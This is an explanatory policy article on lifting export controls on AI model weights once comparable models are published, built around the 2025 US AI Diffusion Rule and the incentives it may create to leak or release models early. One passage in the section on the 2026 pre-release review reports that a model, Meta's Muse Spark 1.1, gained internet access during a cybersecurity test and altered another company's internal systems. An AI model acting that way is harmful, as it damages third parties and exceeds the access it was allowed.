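# Lifting controls on AI models once comparable models are available, and the incentive to leak or release first

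## What does it mean to lift a control because something is already available?

Availability-based decontrol means lifting a legal control on a technology because people can already get that technology, or something comparable, without the controlling government's permission. The United States has long done this with industrial machinery and encryption software. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended the idea to AI models in an export rule that is now defunct.

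Exporting an AI model essentially means sending a file of numbers abroad. These numbers, called model weights, are learned in training and help determine the model's output for a given input. Developers need vast quantities of data and a great deal of computing power to produce them, according to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a guide to the 2025 rule by the law firm WilmerHale. Copying the file afterwards costs almost nothing, and anyone who has it can run and modify the model.

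Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells or grants access to a hosted service. In *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models*, the Department of Commerce credited open weights with making AI tools available to small companies, researchers and nonprofits, but warned that they may also increase the scale and likelihood of harm. Part of the worry is that developers can't see how people use a model on their own machines, as the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes in *Geopolitical Considerations*. OpenAI told the agency that it had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT, and that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. NTIA also concluded from this episode that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

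An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending an item or technology abroad or to foreign persons. In the United States, Congress has delegated the power to control exports to the executive branch through several statutes, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main rules for goods with both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them and keeps the list of controlled items.

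Availability can end such a control in three ways:

- **Publication exemption:** the government stops controlling an item once someone publishes that item.
- **Comparison exemption:** the government does not control an item if something at least as capable is already published.
- **Foreign-availability finding:** officials conclude that buyers can get a comparable item from abroad, and use that conclusion as a ground for decontrol.

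Suppose a company keeps a model on its own servers, and a rival posts a stronger one for anyone to download. A publication exemption would lift controls only on the rival's model. A comparison exemption would also lift them on the company's model, even though nobody outside the company has ever had its weights. A foreign-availability procedure would require the company to show that the rival's model came from a foreign source, and then wait for officials to weigh the evidence.

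### Published items

The publication exemption in US law depends on how section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) defines "published". Unclassified technology or software is published when it has become "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Published technology and software are generally not "subject to the EAR" at all. This goes further than a permission to export, since an exporter of a published item needs no EAR licence for any destination.

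The definition covers subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". It also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that the public has not yet seen, provided its author has submitted it to a journal or an open conference intending it to become public if accepted.

Section 734.7 sets no conditions on who publishes an item, in which country, or how dangerous the item is. It also doesn't expressly require the owner's consent. People could argue either way about whether a leak, meaning a release of weights that their owner did not authorise, counts as publishing, because the file circulates freely in practice but the owner still forbids people to pass it on.

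BIS has kept two kinds of published material under control. Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets separate conditions, including conditions on the corresponding source code. Files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver also remain subject to the EAR. A government can therefore keep controlling material after it is published. In these cases, BIS judged that controlling further exports was worthwhile even though copies were already in circulation.

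An open-source encryption library that meets those conditions, for example, falls outside the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's outline of the encryption rules. WorldECR's *UK ECO decrypts cryptography note* reproduces guidance from Britain's export control office that a commercial product containing the same library may still need a licence, because officials classify each product as a standalone item and not by its components alone. The exemption for a published item therefore does not automatically extend to products built from it.

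### Mass-market encryption

Encryption programs sold in shops were not "published", because their makers charged for them and restricted copying, yet anyone with a little money could buy one. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, dealt with such programs in its Cryptography Note.

The American version of the Note is in *Information Security*, part of the US control list. This version removes items from the main encryption entries if, among other conditions, they are "generally available to the public by being sold, without restriction, from stock" at retail. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Information Security* contains the same test and lists the qualifying means of sale: over the counter, by mail order, by electronic transaction or by telephone.

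Retail sale alone is not enough to lift the control. The British guidance in WorldECR describes the intended products as ones the public can easily acquire, that need little or no support to install, and whose cryptographic functions the user cannot easily change. An open-weight AI model would not easily meet the last condition, since the freedom to modify it is much of the reason people want the weights.

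American mass-market products also stay within the EAR, in a separate class with lighter treatment. BIS at first limited mass-market treatment to products with comparatively short encryption keys, and dropped that limit in June 2002 (Federal Register 2002). The Note also relaxes controls on some components and software of mass-market products. This is a small step towards comparison, because the legal status of one item depends on the availability of another.

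### Foreign availability

The oldest of these ideas concerns foreign suppliers. According to an account of post-war trade controls published by the National Academies, American officials recognised that controls on exports to the Soviet bloc would fail if other countries sold it the same goods freely.

In the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, Congress limited export controls on goods that were already available abroad. Section 4(c) barred the President from imposing controls on goods "available without restriction from sources outside the United States" in significant quantities and of comparable quality. Section 5(f) required the Secretary of Commerce to review foreign supply continuously. The Secretary could not require a licence for an item that was "available in fact" to the controlled countries "in sufficient quantity and of sufficient quality" to make the requirement ineffective.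 This exemption lasted only for "the period of such foreign availability", so the licence requirement could return if the foreign supply ended. Under either section, the President could keep a control by finding that its absence would harm national security. Under section 4(c), a finding of harm to foreign policy was also sufficient.

Congress repealed most of the Act in 2018, but its procedure survives in Part 768 of the EAR, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* reproduces. Four criteria must all hold:

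- *Available-in-fact.* The country in question makes the item itself or can obtain it from a third country.
- *Non-U.S. source.* The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- *Sufficient quantity.* There is enough of the item to make the American control ineffective. For a "controlled country", a list that includes China and Russia, that means enough to meet the country's military needs.
- *Comparable quality.* The foreign item fits the description on the control list and resembles the American one in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life.

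The 1979 text used "sufficient quality", while BIS now requires "comparable quality". The difference could decide a case, because a product plainly worse than the American one may still be sufficient for a foreign army.

A company or trade association starts the procedure by submitting evidence, such as foreign catalogues, photographs or sworn statements. If the evidence looks credible, BIS announces an assessment, gathers information from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, and makes a recommendation. The Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide. The President may override a positive finding, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to end the foreign supply. The procedure covers only items controlled for national security reasons and excludes encryption items that the government moved from the munitions list to the Commerce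 list under a 1996 order.

BIS applied all four criteria to a Chinese product in 2015. The product was the anisotropic plasma dry etcher, a machine that carves circuit patterns into chips used in radars and mobile networks. In July 2014 a trade association, Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International, claimed that China already had comparable machines. BIS opened an assessment that September and visited two sites in China, a manufacturer of the machines and a chip foundry that was using a Chinese-made tool. In a determination published in the Federal Register (2015) the following February, the Under Secretary found that China could get such machines from a Chinese source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so the American control could not achieve its purpose.

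Even then, BIS did not lift the control immediately. The control implemented a Wassenaar entry, so BIS sent the State Department a proposal to have that entry removed. In May 2015 BIS made the machines eligible for a standing exception to the licence requirement (Federal Register, 2015).

The etching case took about five months from the opening of the assessment, but earlier cases took far longer. *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the Commerce Department averaged 16 months per case, though the 1979 Act had envisaged 90 days. Some unfinished cases had been open for up to 47 months. The department had trouble getting evidence and was reluctant to publish a finding without the Defense Department's agreement. At that pace, an AI model could be obsolete before officials decided whether a foreign equivalent existed.

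The criteria also fit AI weights poorly. Requiring that a product be available in sufficient quantity makes sense for etching machines, because a factory in China can build only so many a year and supply may not meet military demand. Model weights can be copied without limit, so the first download satisfies the requirement, although a buyer still needs chips to run the model.

### The comparison exemption

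A comparison exemption depends on whether a comparable substitute exists, as foreign-availability law does, and applies automatically, as the publication exemption does. The 2025 rule on model weights is an example. It left uncontrolled any closed-weight model less powerful than the most powerful published model, with power measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as WilmerHale explains. The rule is no longer in force, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

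Such a test is much less work for exporters and officials, because the exporter only compares two numbers and nobody has to visit a factory or estimate a foreign army's needs. It is also less accurate, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in what they can do. The result depends heavily on the baseline, the set of models and tools treated as already available when someone judges a new model. An automatic comparison lets whoever publishes the most powerful model move the baseline for everyone, whereas under a foreign-availability procedure officials decide case by case whether it has moved.

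### The case for decontrol

Defenders of decontrol say a licence requirement is meant to keep an item from someone who would otherwise have it. They argue that if that person can buy an equivalent from another country, or download one, the requirement fails to do this and only burdens the country that imposes it. The domestic seller pays for the application, waits for an answer and may lose the order to a foreign competitor, while law-abiding users also wait or make do with something worse.

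The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the same justification for its foreign-availability programme, which is meant "to reduce burdens of licensing where export controls have become ineffective". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, some advocates also argue on security grounds that lost competitiveness, market share and jobs weaken the industries on which national security partly depends. Their opponents hold that security must come first, and that export controls can be effective against proliferators and hostile states.

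Current U.S. law still leaves room for controls on items that are widely available abroad. Congress wrote in a 2018 policy statement, now in the U.S. Code, that unilateral controls on such items are generally "less effective in preventing end-users from acquiring those items" and should be limited to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. The case for lifting a control depends on how good the substitute is. If the freely available product is somewhat worse, or harder to obtain or maintain, a control on the better one still denies an adversary something.

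Critics object that if governments lift a control once a comparable model is available, a leaker, a foreign developer or the first company to publish can end the control for every other developer by releasing one. Any of them who would gain from that has a reason to release a model, and to do it early.

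## How have US rules for AI models treated published weights?

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave AI model weights their own entry on the US control list, ECCN 4E091. Most of this long rule was about advanced chips, and the entry on weights took up about a page. Two notes at the end of the entry set out how publication affected the controls.

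The entry covered the weights of any model "trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". A developer needed a licence to send them to any other country. BIS would presume against granting one, except for 18 allied destinations such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in those places did not have to apply if they met certain security conditions. The control also applied to closed models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted services, so foreign customers could still use controlled models through them.

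The Bureau of Industry and Security singled out weights because anyone who holds them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and a single theft is hard to undo. It wrote that a terrorist group that obtained the weights of an advanced model "could potentially gain permanent access" to everything the model can do.

### The threshold

The count of operations included the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation. The entry's technical notes give the calculation for a simple network with N weights. Each training example takes 2N operations to run forward through the network and 4N to pass corrections back, so training on D examples takes 6ND operations. A model with a trillion weights therefore reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion examples, which for a language model are fragments of words.

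The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations largely because of which models were already available. Developers had stored smaller models all over the world, and foreign suppliers offered them too, so BIS thought that controlling them "would be ineffective". It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The threshold was therefore a judgement about foreign availability, but BIS made that judgement once for a whole class of models, without the case-by-case procedure it uses for machinery.

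### Published models

Note 1 exempted any model weights that had been "published" in the sense of section 734.7, however large the model was. An American developer with a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to send the weights to one Brazilian company, and BIS would probably have refused one. But it could have posted the weights online for everyone, including that company, without a licence.

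The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the exemption partly on the grounds that it did not yet know of any open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also weighed the benefits for researchers and for small companies, which had built many of the leading translation applications on open weights. Governments can also examine open models for risks.

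BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and said the government would keep watching. But under Note 1, even an open-weight model more capable than every closed one would have remained exempt until BIS amended the rule.

### Closed models below the best published one

Note 2 contained the comparison exemption. Applying it took slightly more than comparing the training totals of two models:

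1. Identify the most advanced published model.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to match that model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods.
3. Compare this number with the operations used to train the closed model. If the closed model used fewer, it needs no licence under the entry.

To be exempt, a closed model had to stay below the estimate from the second step. BIS added that this number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so a company could keep relying on the exemption after someone found a more efficient way to train. The estimate could still rise whenever someone published a better model. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a scale that could "float upwards" with open-weight models.

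A developer could classify its own model if it relied on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. Otherwise it could ask BIS for a ruling.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it made the exemption partly to reduce the economic cost to developers of closed models. It also argued that people planning harm would have no incentive to divert a closed model when a more powerful one was free to download.

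### A worked example

Suppose Company A has a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and Company B has one trained with 4 × 10²⁶. No published model comes close to either, so both companies need licences to export their weights. Then someone publishes Model C, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If C's developer used the most efficient published methods, the licensing threshold equals C's training total.

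| Model | Training operations | Before C's release | After C's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 2 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| B (closed) | 4 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| C (published) | 3 × 10²⁶ | Licence needed, if US rules reach it | No licence needed |

C's publisher, which could be a Chinese company, a French university or one of A's American competitors, has in effect decided that Company A's model is no longer controlled. Officials might still have to estimate the bar, but they would not be deciding whether A's weights were safe to export, and those weights may be as dangerous in the wrong hands as they were before the controls were lifted.

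The result changes if C's developer used more computing power than necessary. If efficient published methods could produce an equally capable model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 1.5 × 10²⁶ and A still needs a licence. A publisher could not exempt other companies' models from the licence requirement just by using more computing power, because C also had to do well on benchmarks.

### Models built on published weights

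People who download an open model often train it further, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not want ordinary fine-tuning to bring a model back under control. Note 1 therefore also exempted private models derived from published weights, up to a limit on the additional training. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the threshold in Note 2, whichever was higher. BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in its explanatory preamble but used 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the entry itself, which was the operative text.

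The two limits are equal when the bar is at 10²⁶. Above that, the percentage limit is higher, so the allowance grows with the best published model. In the example, with the bar at 3 × 10²⁶, a company could download C, add up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations of private training and export the result without a licence. The finished model could have taken up to 3.75 × 10²⁶ operations in total to train, yet a company that had trained a closed model from scratch with 3.5 × 10²⁶ would still need a licence.

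Publication also affected how developers counted the operations used to train their own models. Some developers use one model to generate training data for another. If more than ten percent of the new model's training operations used unpublished data from a single such model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. The developer also had to add the operations used to train the model that generated the data, unless that model's weights were published. Presumably BIS wanted to stop companies from training an enormous model, using it to train a smaller one, and then exporting the smaller one as if it had taken little compute to make.

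### Why training operations, and what that choice does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the amount of computation "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that, for a fixed model design, more computation generally gives better results. Developers also set a computing budget before they start training, so they would know early whether they were likely to need a licence. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

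Computation is weakest as a proxy for capability when closed models are compared with published ones, which is the comparison the exemption relies on. The bar depended on how capable the published model was, but the test ignored the closed model's own capabilities. BIS explained its decision to leave open weights uncontrolled partly by saying that proprietary algorithms let closed developers get more capability from the same computation. Company A's model, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, might therefore be better than Model C, with 3 × 10²⁶, and would still be exempt. If so, the argument that nobody would bother to steal A's model would be wrong, because its weights would offer capabilities that a thief could not get by downloading a published model.

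The test could also fail by keeping controls on models after a better one had been published. Suppose a very efficient developer published a model better than A's and B's, trained with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, along with its methods. (DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was already releasing strong models trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.) The bar would then be at most 5 × 10²⁵, below the level at which the control began, so A and B would still need licences even though anyone could download something better. If the developer kept its methods secret, officials would have to base their estimate on older, less efficient methods, and the resulting higher bar could free A from the control.

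An aggregate of benchmarks is also a poor measure of particular dangers. BIS warned, among other risks, that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons. A published model might earn a high overall score through coding and general knowledge while being mediocre at biology. Its release could still lift controls on a closed model that was much better at biology, as long as the closed model had used fewer training operations than the threshold.

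### Non-enforcement and rescission

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

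The announcement also referred to a rescission, but the department had not yet taken the legal steps to repeal the rule. A year later, the GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the blanket promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the 2025 controls, because the government has five years to bring a case and might later adopt a stricter enforcement policy.

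BIS planned to repeal the rule formally by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The repeal came in a new rule that took effect on 19 November. The new rule removed ECCN 4E091 and the provision that extended it to weights made abroad, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. It mainly restricts chips and the data centres that rent out their computing power. BIS is still accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

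As of December 2026, the entry no longer exists. The government can still restrict particular models, as it did in June 2026 with an export control order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos (Tech Brew, *The White House sets open weights free*). Because BIS never enforced the comparison exemption, there is no record of how developers would have behaved under it.

### The 2026 pre-release review

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating the cyber capabilities of AI models before their public release. It did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know its scope mainly from insiders' accounts to reporters. Tech Brew writes that, according to those accounts, the review covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk and excludes open-weight models.

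Companies can decline the review, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls it "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses might face export controls or some other intervention. If he's right, an exemption from the review has some value to a developer.

This exemption goes further than the one in ECCN 4E091. The 2025 rule exempted weights once they were public, and closed models once a better model was public. The review is supposed to happen before release, when nobody outside the company can download the model. If the reports are accurate, a developer can avoid the review just by planning to publish, even if no comparable model is available yet.

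During a cybersecurity test, the closed version 1.1 of Meta's Muse Spark gained internet access because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the same rigorous testing just because Meta plans to give it away.

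The White House had not explained the exclusion when Tech Brew reported it. Tech Brew suggests that a review may seem pointless if anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, but considers it more likely that the administration wants American companies to build more open models and compete with China's. MacCarthy also points to lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, against export controls and other restrictions that some officials had suggested for Chinese open models.

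The argument about safeguards is weaker than it looks. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for instance by fine-tuning them. A more direct answer is that the review is meant to measure what a model can do, and testers can do that with the safeguards switched off. For an open-weight model, a bad result can't make much difference after release, because nobody can recall the weights. A bigger obstacle is that the review is voluntary, so a Chinese developer could decline to take part. MacCarthy would therefore require any model sold or released in the American market, open or closed, to comply with US safety protocols.

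## How can such a rule reward leaks and early release?

The objection to lifting controls once comparable models are available has two parts. One is that whoever releases a model first decides which controls apply to everyone else. The other is that the rule gives someone a reason to release a model they would otherwise have kept private.

An exemption that lifts controls once comparable models are available can let outsiders decide when the controls end without giving them an incentive to release anything. Suppose a European university publishes a strong model so that other researchers can study it, and nobody involved has thought about American export law. The university would lift the controls on weaker American models without meaning to and without gaining anything from it. The incentive can also exist while the government keeps the decision, as when someone releases a model hoping to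 lift a control but officials refuse to count it.

### When does decontrol make a release worthwhile?

The rule gives someone a reason to release a model when

*q* × *G* > *P* + *L*

Here *G* is what the releaser gains if the control ends, *q* is the chance that the release ends it, *P* is the expected penalty for releasing, and *L* is the commercial loss from giving the model away.

Suppose a developer would earn $200 million from foreign contracts for customised versions of its model if the model were decontrolled, and it sees a 60 percent chance that publishing the basic model will lead to decontrol. The expected gain from publishing is $120 million. If publishing would cost the developer $300 million in lost sales, it keeps the model private. But if the model is a year old and has only $50 million in sales left to lose, publishing is profitable as long as the expected penalty is below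 $70 million.

The chance *q* is low if officials might refuse to treat the model as published. It is also low if someone else is about to publish an equally good model, because the control would then end anyway.

*L* can be negative, because companies often profit from publishing a model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that an open model can attract users to a company's other products, undercut a competitor's paid service or become a technical standard. A company that expects to profit from publishing would do so with or without the rule. The rule only changes the decision of someone who would otherwise lose by releasing the model, but by less than the expected gain from decontrol.

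Under the 2025 American rule, *G* would often have been modest. The rule did not restrict hosted services, so decontrol would have helped only with business that required sending the weights abroad, such as installing a model on a customer's own machines.

### Developers that publish their own models

A publication exemption gives a developer relief from regulation in return for giving its model away. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse this trade. They had in mind laws such as the EU's AI Act, which spares open-source models some disclosure duties. In their model, a developer chooses how open to make its model, and another company then pays to adapt it. The developer pays a regulatory cost *p* unless its model is open enough to qualify for the exemption. It opens the model only if

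*p* > θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − *c*)α₁]

The threshold θ, between 0 and 1, is how open the model must be to qualify. The model's performance is α₀ at first and α₁ after the other company has adapted it, and revenue equals α₁. A closed developer keeps a share δ of that revenue but pays hosting costs of *c* per unit of performance. Opening the model brings a reputational benefit of ε per unit of performance, but doing so safely and with proper documentation costs more when α₀ is high.

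For example, with θ = 0.5, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15, *c* = 0.01 and no performance gain from adaptation, the developer opens a model with performance 1 only when the regulatory cost exceeds 0.67, and a model with performance 5 only when it exceeds 3.35. Developers of strong models may therefore treat regulation as a business expense and stay closed. In that case, raising the regulatory cost makes both companies worse off without making the model more open, and a very high cost combined with a very demanding threshold can drive the developer out of the market.

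*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major language models on a widely used benchmark scored out of 100. Developers whose model scored ten points above the best open model were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. This is only an association, but it suggests that developers lose the most commercially from the releases that would raise the baseline most.

Under the 2025 rule, a developer could have reduced this loss by publishing a basic model and exporting a better private version within Note 1's allowance for extra training. This is probably the clearest way the rule could have rewarded a company for publishing.

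The comparison exemption in Note 2 offered a different reward, because a company could publish one model to lift the controls on another that it kept closed. But the published model had to set a threshold above the number of operations used to train the closed one, and a company that gives away its better model has little left to sell. The strategy makes sense mainly when training operations are a poor measure of quality and the closed model is more valuable than the published one.

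### Freeing competitors as well

A company that publishes under a comparison exemption also lifts controls on its competitors' weaker models. In a close race, this may be reason enough not to publish. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) presents a model in which each developer cares about how far it is ahead of or behind its best competitor. Publishing brings a developer outside help, such as bug fixes and new recruits, but its competitors also learn from what it publishes. In that model, the developer publishes only if its own gain is larger than the improvement in its best competitor's position.

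Suppose the leading developer's progress stands at 100 and its nearest competitor's at 90. If publishing adds 5 to the leader and 8 to the competitor, the lead shrinks from 10 to 7, so the leader does not publish. A third developer stands at 60. If publishing adds 5 to its own progress and only 1 to the leader's, its gap with the leader shrinks from 40 to 36. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers who have fallen behind have more reason to publish.

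They do not model a rule that lifts controls in response to a release, but one is easy to add. If decontrol is worth 4 points to the publisher and 4 to its best competitor, the two gains cancel out and the rule adds no motive to release. The publisher benefits only if decontrol helps it more than it helps that competitor. This could happen under the 2025 rule, which would generally have kept licences in place for closed models stronger than the published one. A trailing developer could free its private versions from licensing while the leader still needed licences.

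Competitors can also free-ride, each waiting for another to publish the model that would lift the controls. Suppose ten companies would each gain $50 million from decontrol, and publishing a suitable model would cost $200 million. None would publish alone, even though together they would gain $500 million. They could solve this by sharing the cost of an open model, perhaps through a trade association.

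Even when each company would gain more from publication than publishing would cost it, each prefers to wait for another to publish. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* companies each gain *G* if anyone publishes, at a cost *K* to the publisher. A company is indifferent between publishing and waiting when the chance that all the others wait is *K*/*G*. If *K* is half of *G* and there are two companies, each has a 50 percent chance of publishing, so the chance that at least one does is 75 percent. With ten companies, each has only about a 7 percent chance of publishing, and the chance that at least one does falls to 54 percent.

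A publication exemption creates less free-riding, because each company has to publish its own model to escape the control on it. Competitors can still download a published model and build on it.

### Foreign developers and leakers

A foreign developer can usually ignore the penalty term because American officials have little power to punish it for publishing. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future models in China but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. The decision claim is therefore strong for foreign releases, but the incentive claim is much weaker, because a foreign company that leads the United States to lift its controls helps its American competitors export. If it publishes anyway, it probably has other reasons, such as catching up or winning users.

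A foreign government's interests could differ from its companies'. It might want American weights stored in more countries, where its spies could steal them more easily. But the theft would be worthwhile only if the closed weights offered something the published model lacked.

The model's owner bears the commercial loss from a leak. Leakers risk prosecution and dismissal, and they rarely have a model of their own to export, so they would gain almost nothing from decontrol. When someone leaked Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023, the US control list had no entry for AI model weights, so the leaker can hardly have been trying to remove one. The rule could motivate a leak by someone with a stake in a competing company, or by an owner who wanted the legal effects of publication without the responsibility for it. Even then, it is unclear whether officials would count leaked weights as published.

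The incentive to release first is most plausible for a developer with an older or second-rate model to give away and a related private product to export. With leakers and foreign developers, the serious concern is that a leak or release would lift controls on other developers' models, whatever the motive.

### The unilateralist's curse

One person can end up deciding for everyone even if nobody acts selfishly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each acts on their own estimate of whether it would be good overall. Some will overestimate the benefits, and only one of them needs to go ahead. The most optimistic person therefore decides, even though the average estimate may be accurate.

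One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* thought this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They worked out the mechanism and published it, so the governments' restraint no longer kept it secret.

If each of *N* developers has an independent chance *p* of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model this year. The chance of at least one release is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With twenty developers, it is about 64 percent. With ten developers facing the same odds every year for five years, it is about 92 percent.

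In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each developer's chance of releasing comes from errors of judgement. If the true value of a release is −1 and each developer's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, each has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the release would do good. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and releases is about 50 percent.

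These calculations assume that developers decide independently, which is doubtful in an industry where companies watch each other closely. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of releasing in a given year, the chance that at least one does must be between 5 and 50 percent. It would be 5 percent if all ten would release in response to the same event, and 50 percent if no two would ever release in the same year.

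An incentive to release would make the unilateralist's curse worse. If the rule raised each developer's chance of releasing from 5 to 6 percent, the chance of at least one release among ten developers would rise from 40 to 46 percent. Adding developers also makes a release more likely when each acts on its own judgement. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, adding developers makes a release less likely, because each waits for another to take on the burden.

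Commey models how soon a substitute becomes available by adding up the rates of the separate routes to one, including theft, leaks, independent development and foreign releases. The model assumes each rate is constant. If a comparable model became available through foreign releases at a rate of 0.5 a year, domestic publication at 0.3 and leaks at 0.1, the total would be 0.9 and the expected wait about 13 months. Preventing every leak would lengthen the wait only to 15 months. With numbers like these, better security at American companies would do little to keep the baseline from rising. Nobody knows the real rates, and Commey lists the time well-resourced adversaries need to obtain an adequate substitute among the quantities researchers have yet to measure.

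One remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is to defer to an institution that decides for the whole group. An export licensing agency can do this within one country. A comparison exemption partly undoes this remedy by giving the decision back to the most optimistic developer. It also makes a mistaken release more harmful, because other companies may then legally export their closed models as well. Even without the exemption, national licensing can't solve the whole problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national laws, the government that thinks most highly of the activity is the most likely to allow it.

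Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not support discouraging unilateral action, since dissidents and mavericks have often brought about progress that their contemporaries opposed. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission in arguing against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. This is a fair objection to stopping developers from publishing, because some releases that most developers oppose will turn out well. It is a weaker argument for a comparison exemption, under which a developer who is rightly optimistic about their own model also lifts controls on models they may never have seen.

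### Why the baseline rises but does not fall

Open-weight releases are irreversible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A website can delete a model's weights, but anyone who has downloaded them still has a copy and can share it.

Under a comparison exemption, the best model published so far sets the baseline. The baseline rises whenever someone releases a stronger model, and other developers can't lower it by keeping their own models private, even if most of them do so for years.

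The 1979 Act, by contrast, let a control return once foreign supply ended. That makes sense for industrial machinery, because a factory can close and its machines eventually wear out. Model weights don't wear out, and once they are public, their supply doesn't depend on the original developer staying in business.

A government could still change the rule, for example by excluding leaked models from the baseline or setting a fixed threshold. But it might act too late, because a single release can lead to many other transfers that nobody can reverse. If Company A has already used the exemption to export its closed weights, restoring the licence requirement would stop further exports but would not retrieve the copies that foreign customers already hold.

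Defenders of decontrol can answer that the release has already changed what people are able to do, and that lifting the control only brings the law into line with that change. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions by a single country are unlikely to contain weights that anyone can copy, and that they may push users towards services with less oversight. This argument is strong for a publication exemption but weaker for a comparison exemption, because Company A's weights are not in circulation, and withholding them still has some effect unless the published model is an adequate substitute.

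Whether one model can adequately replace another depends on the use. Commey gives the example of a model that can replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network on its own.

### What evidence would settle the two claims?

The claim that whoever releases a model can decide when a control ends would be confirmed by a case in which a release ended the control on another company's model and officials had no power to prevent it. The text of the 2025 comparison exemption supports the claim, but exporters never had to rely on the exemption. The claim would be wrong in practice if officials could refuse to count a release, or kept the threshold low enough that releases rarely freed any model from control. It would matter less if companies would have got their licences anyway.

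The incentive claim needs evidence about motives. The best evidence would be internal documents or testimony showing that a developer published a model to escape a control and would otherwise have kept it closed. Timing could also help, for example if releases clustered between the announcement of a control and the date it took effect. It would also be suspicious if a company published a model just capable enough to free its own closed product from the control, especially if it had never published anything comparable before.

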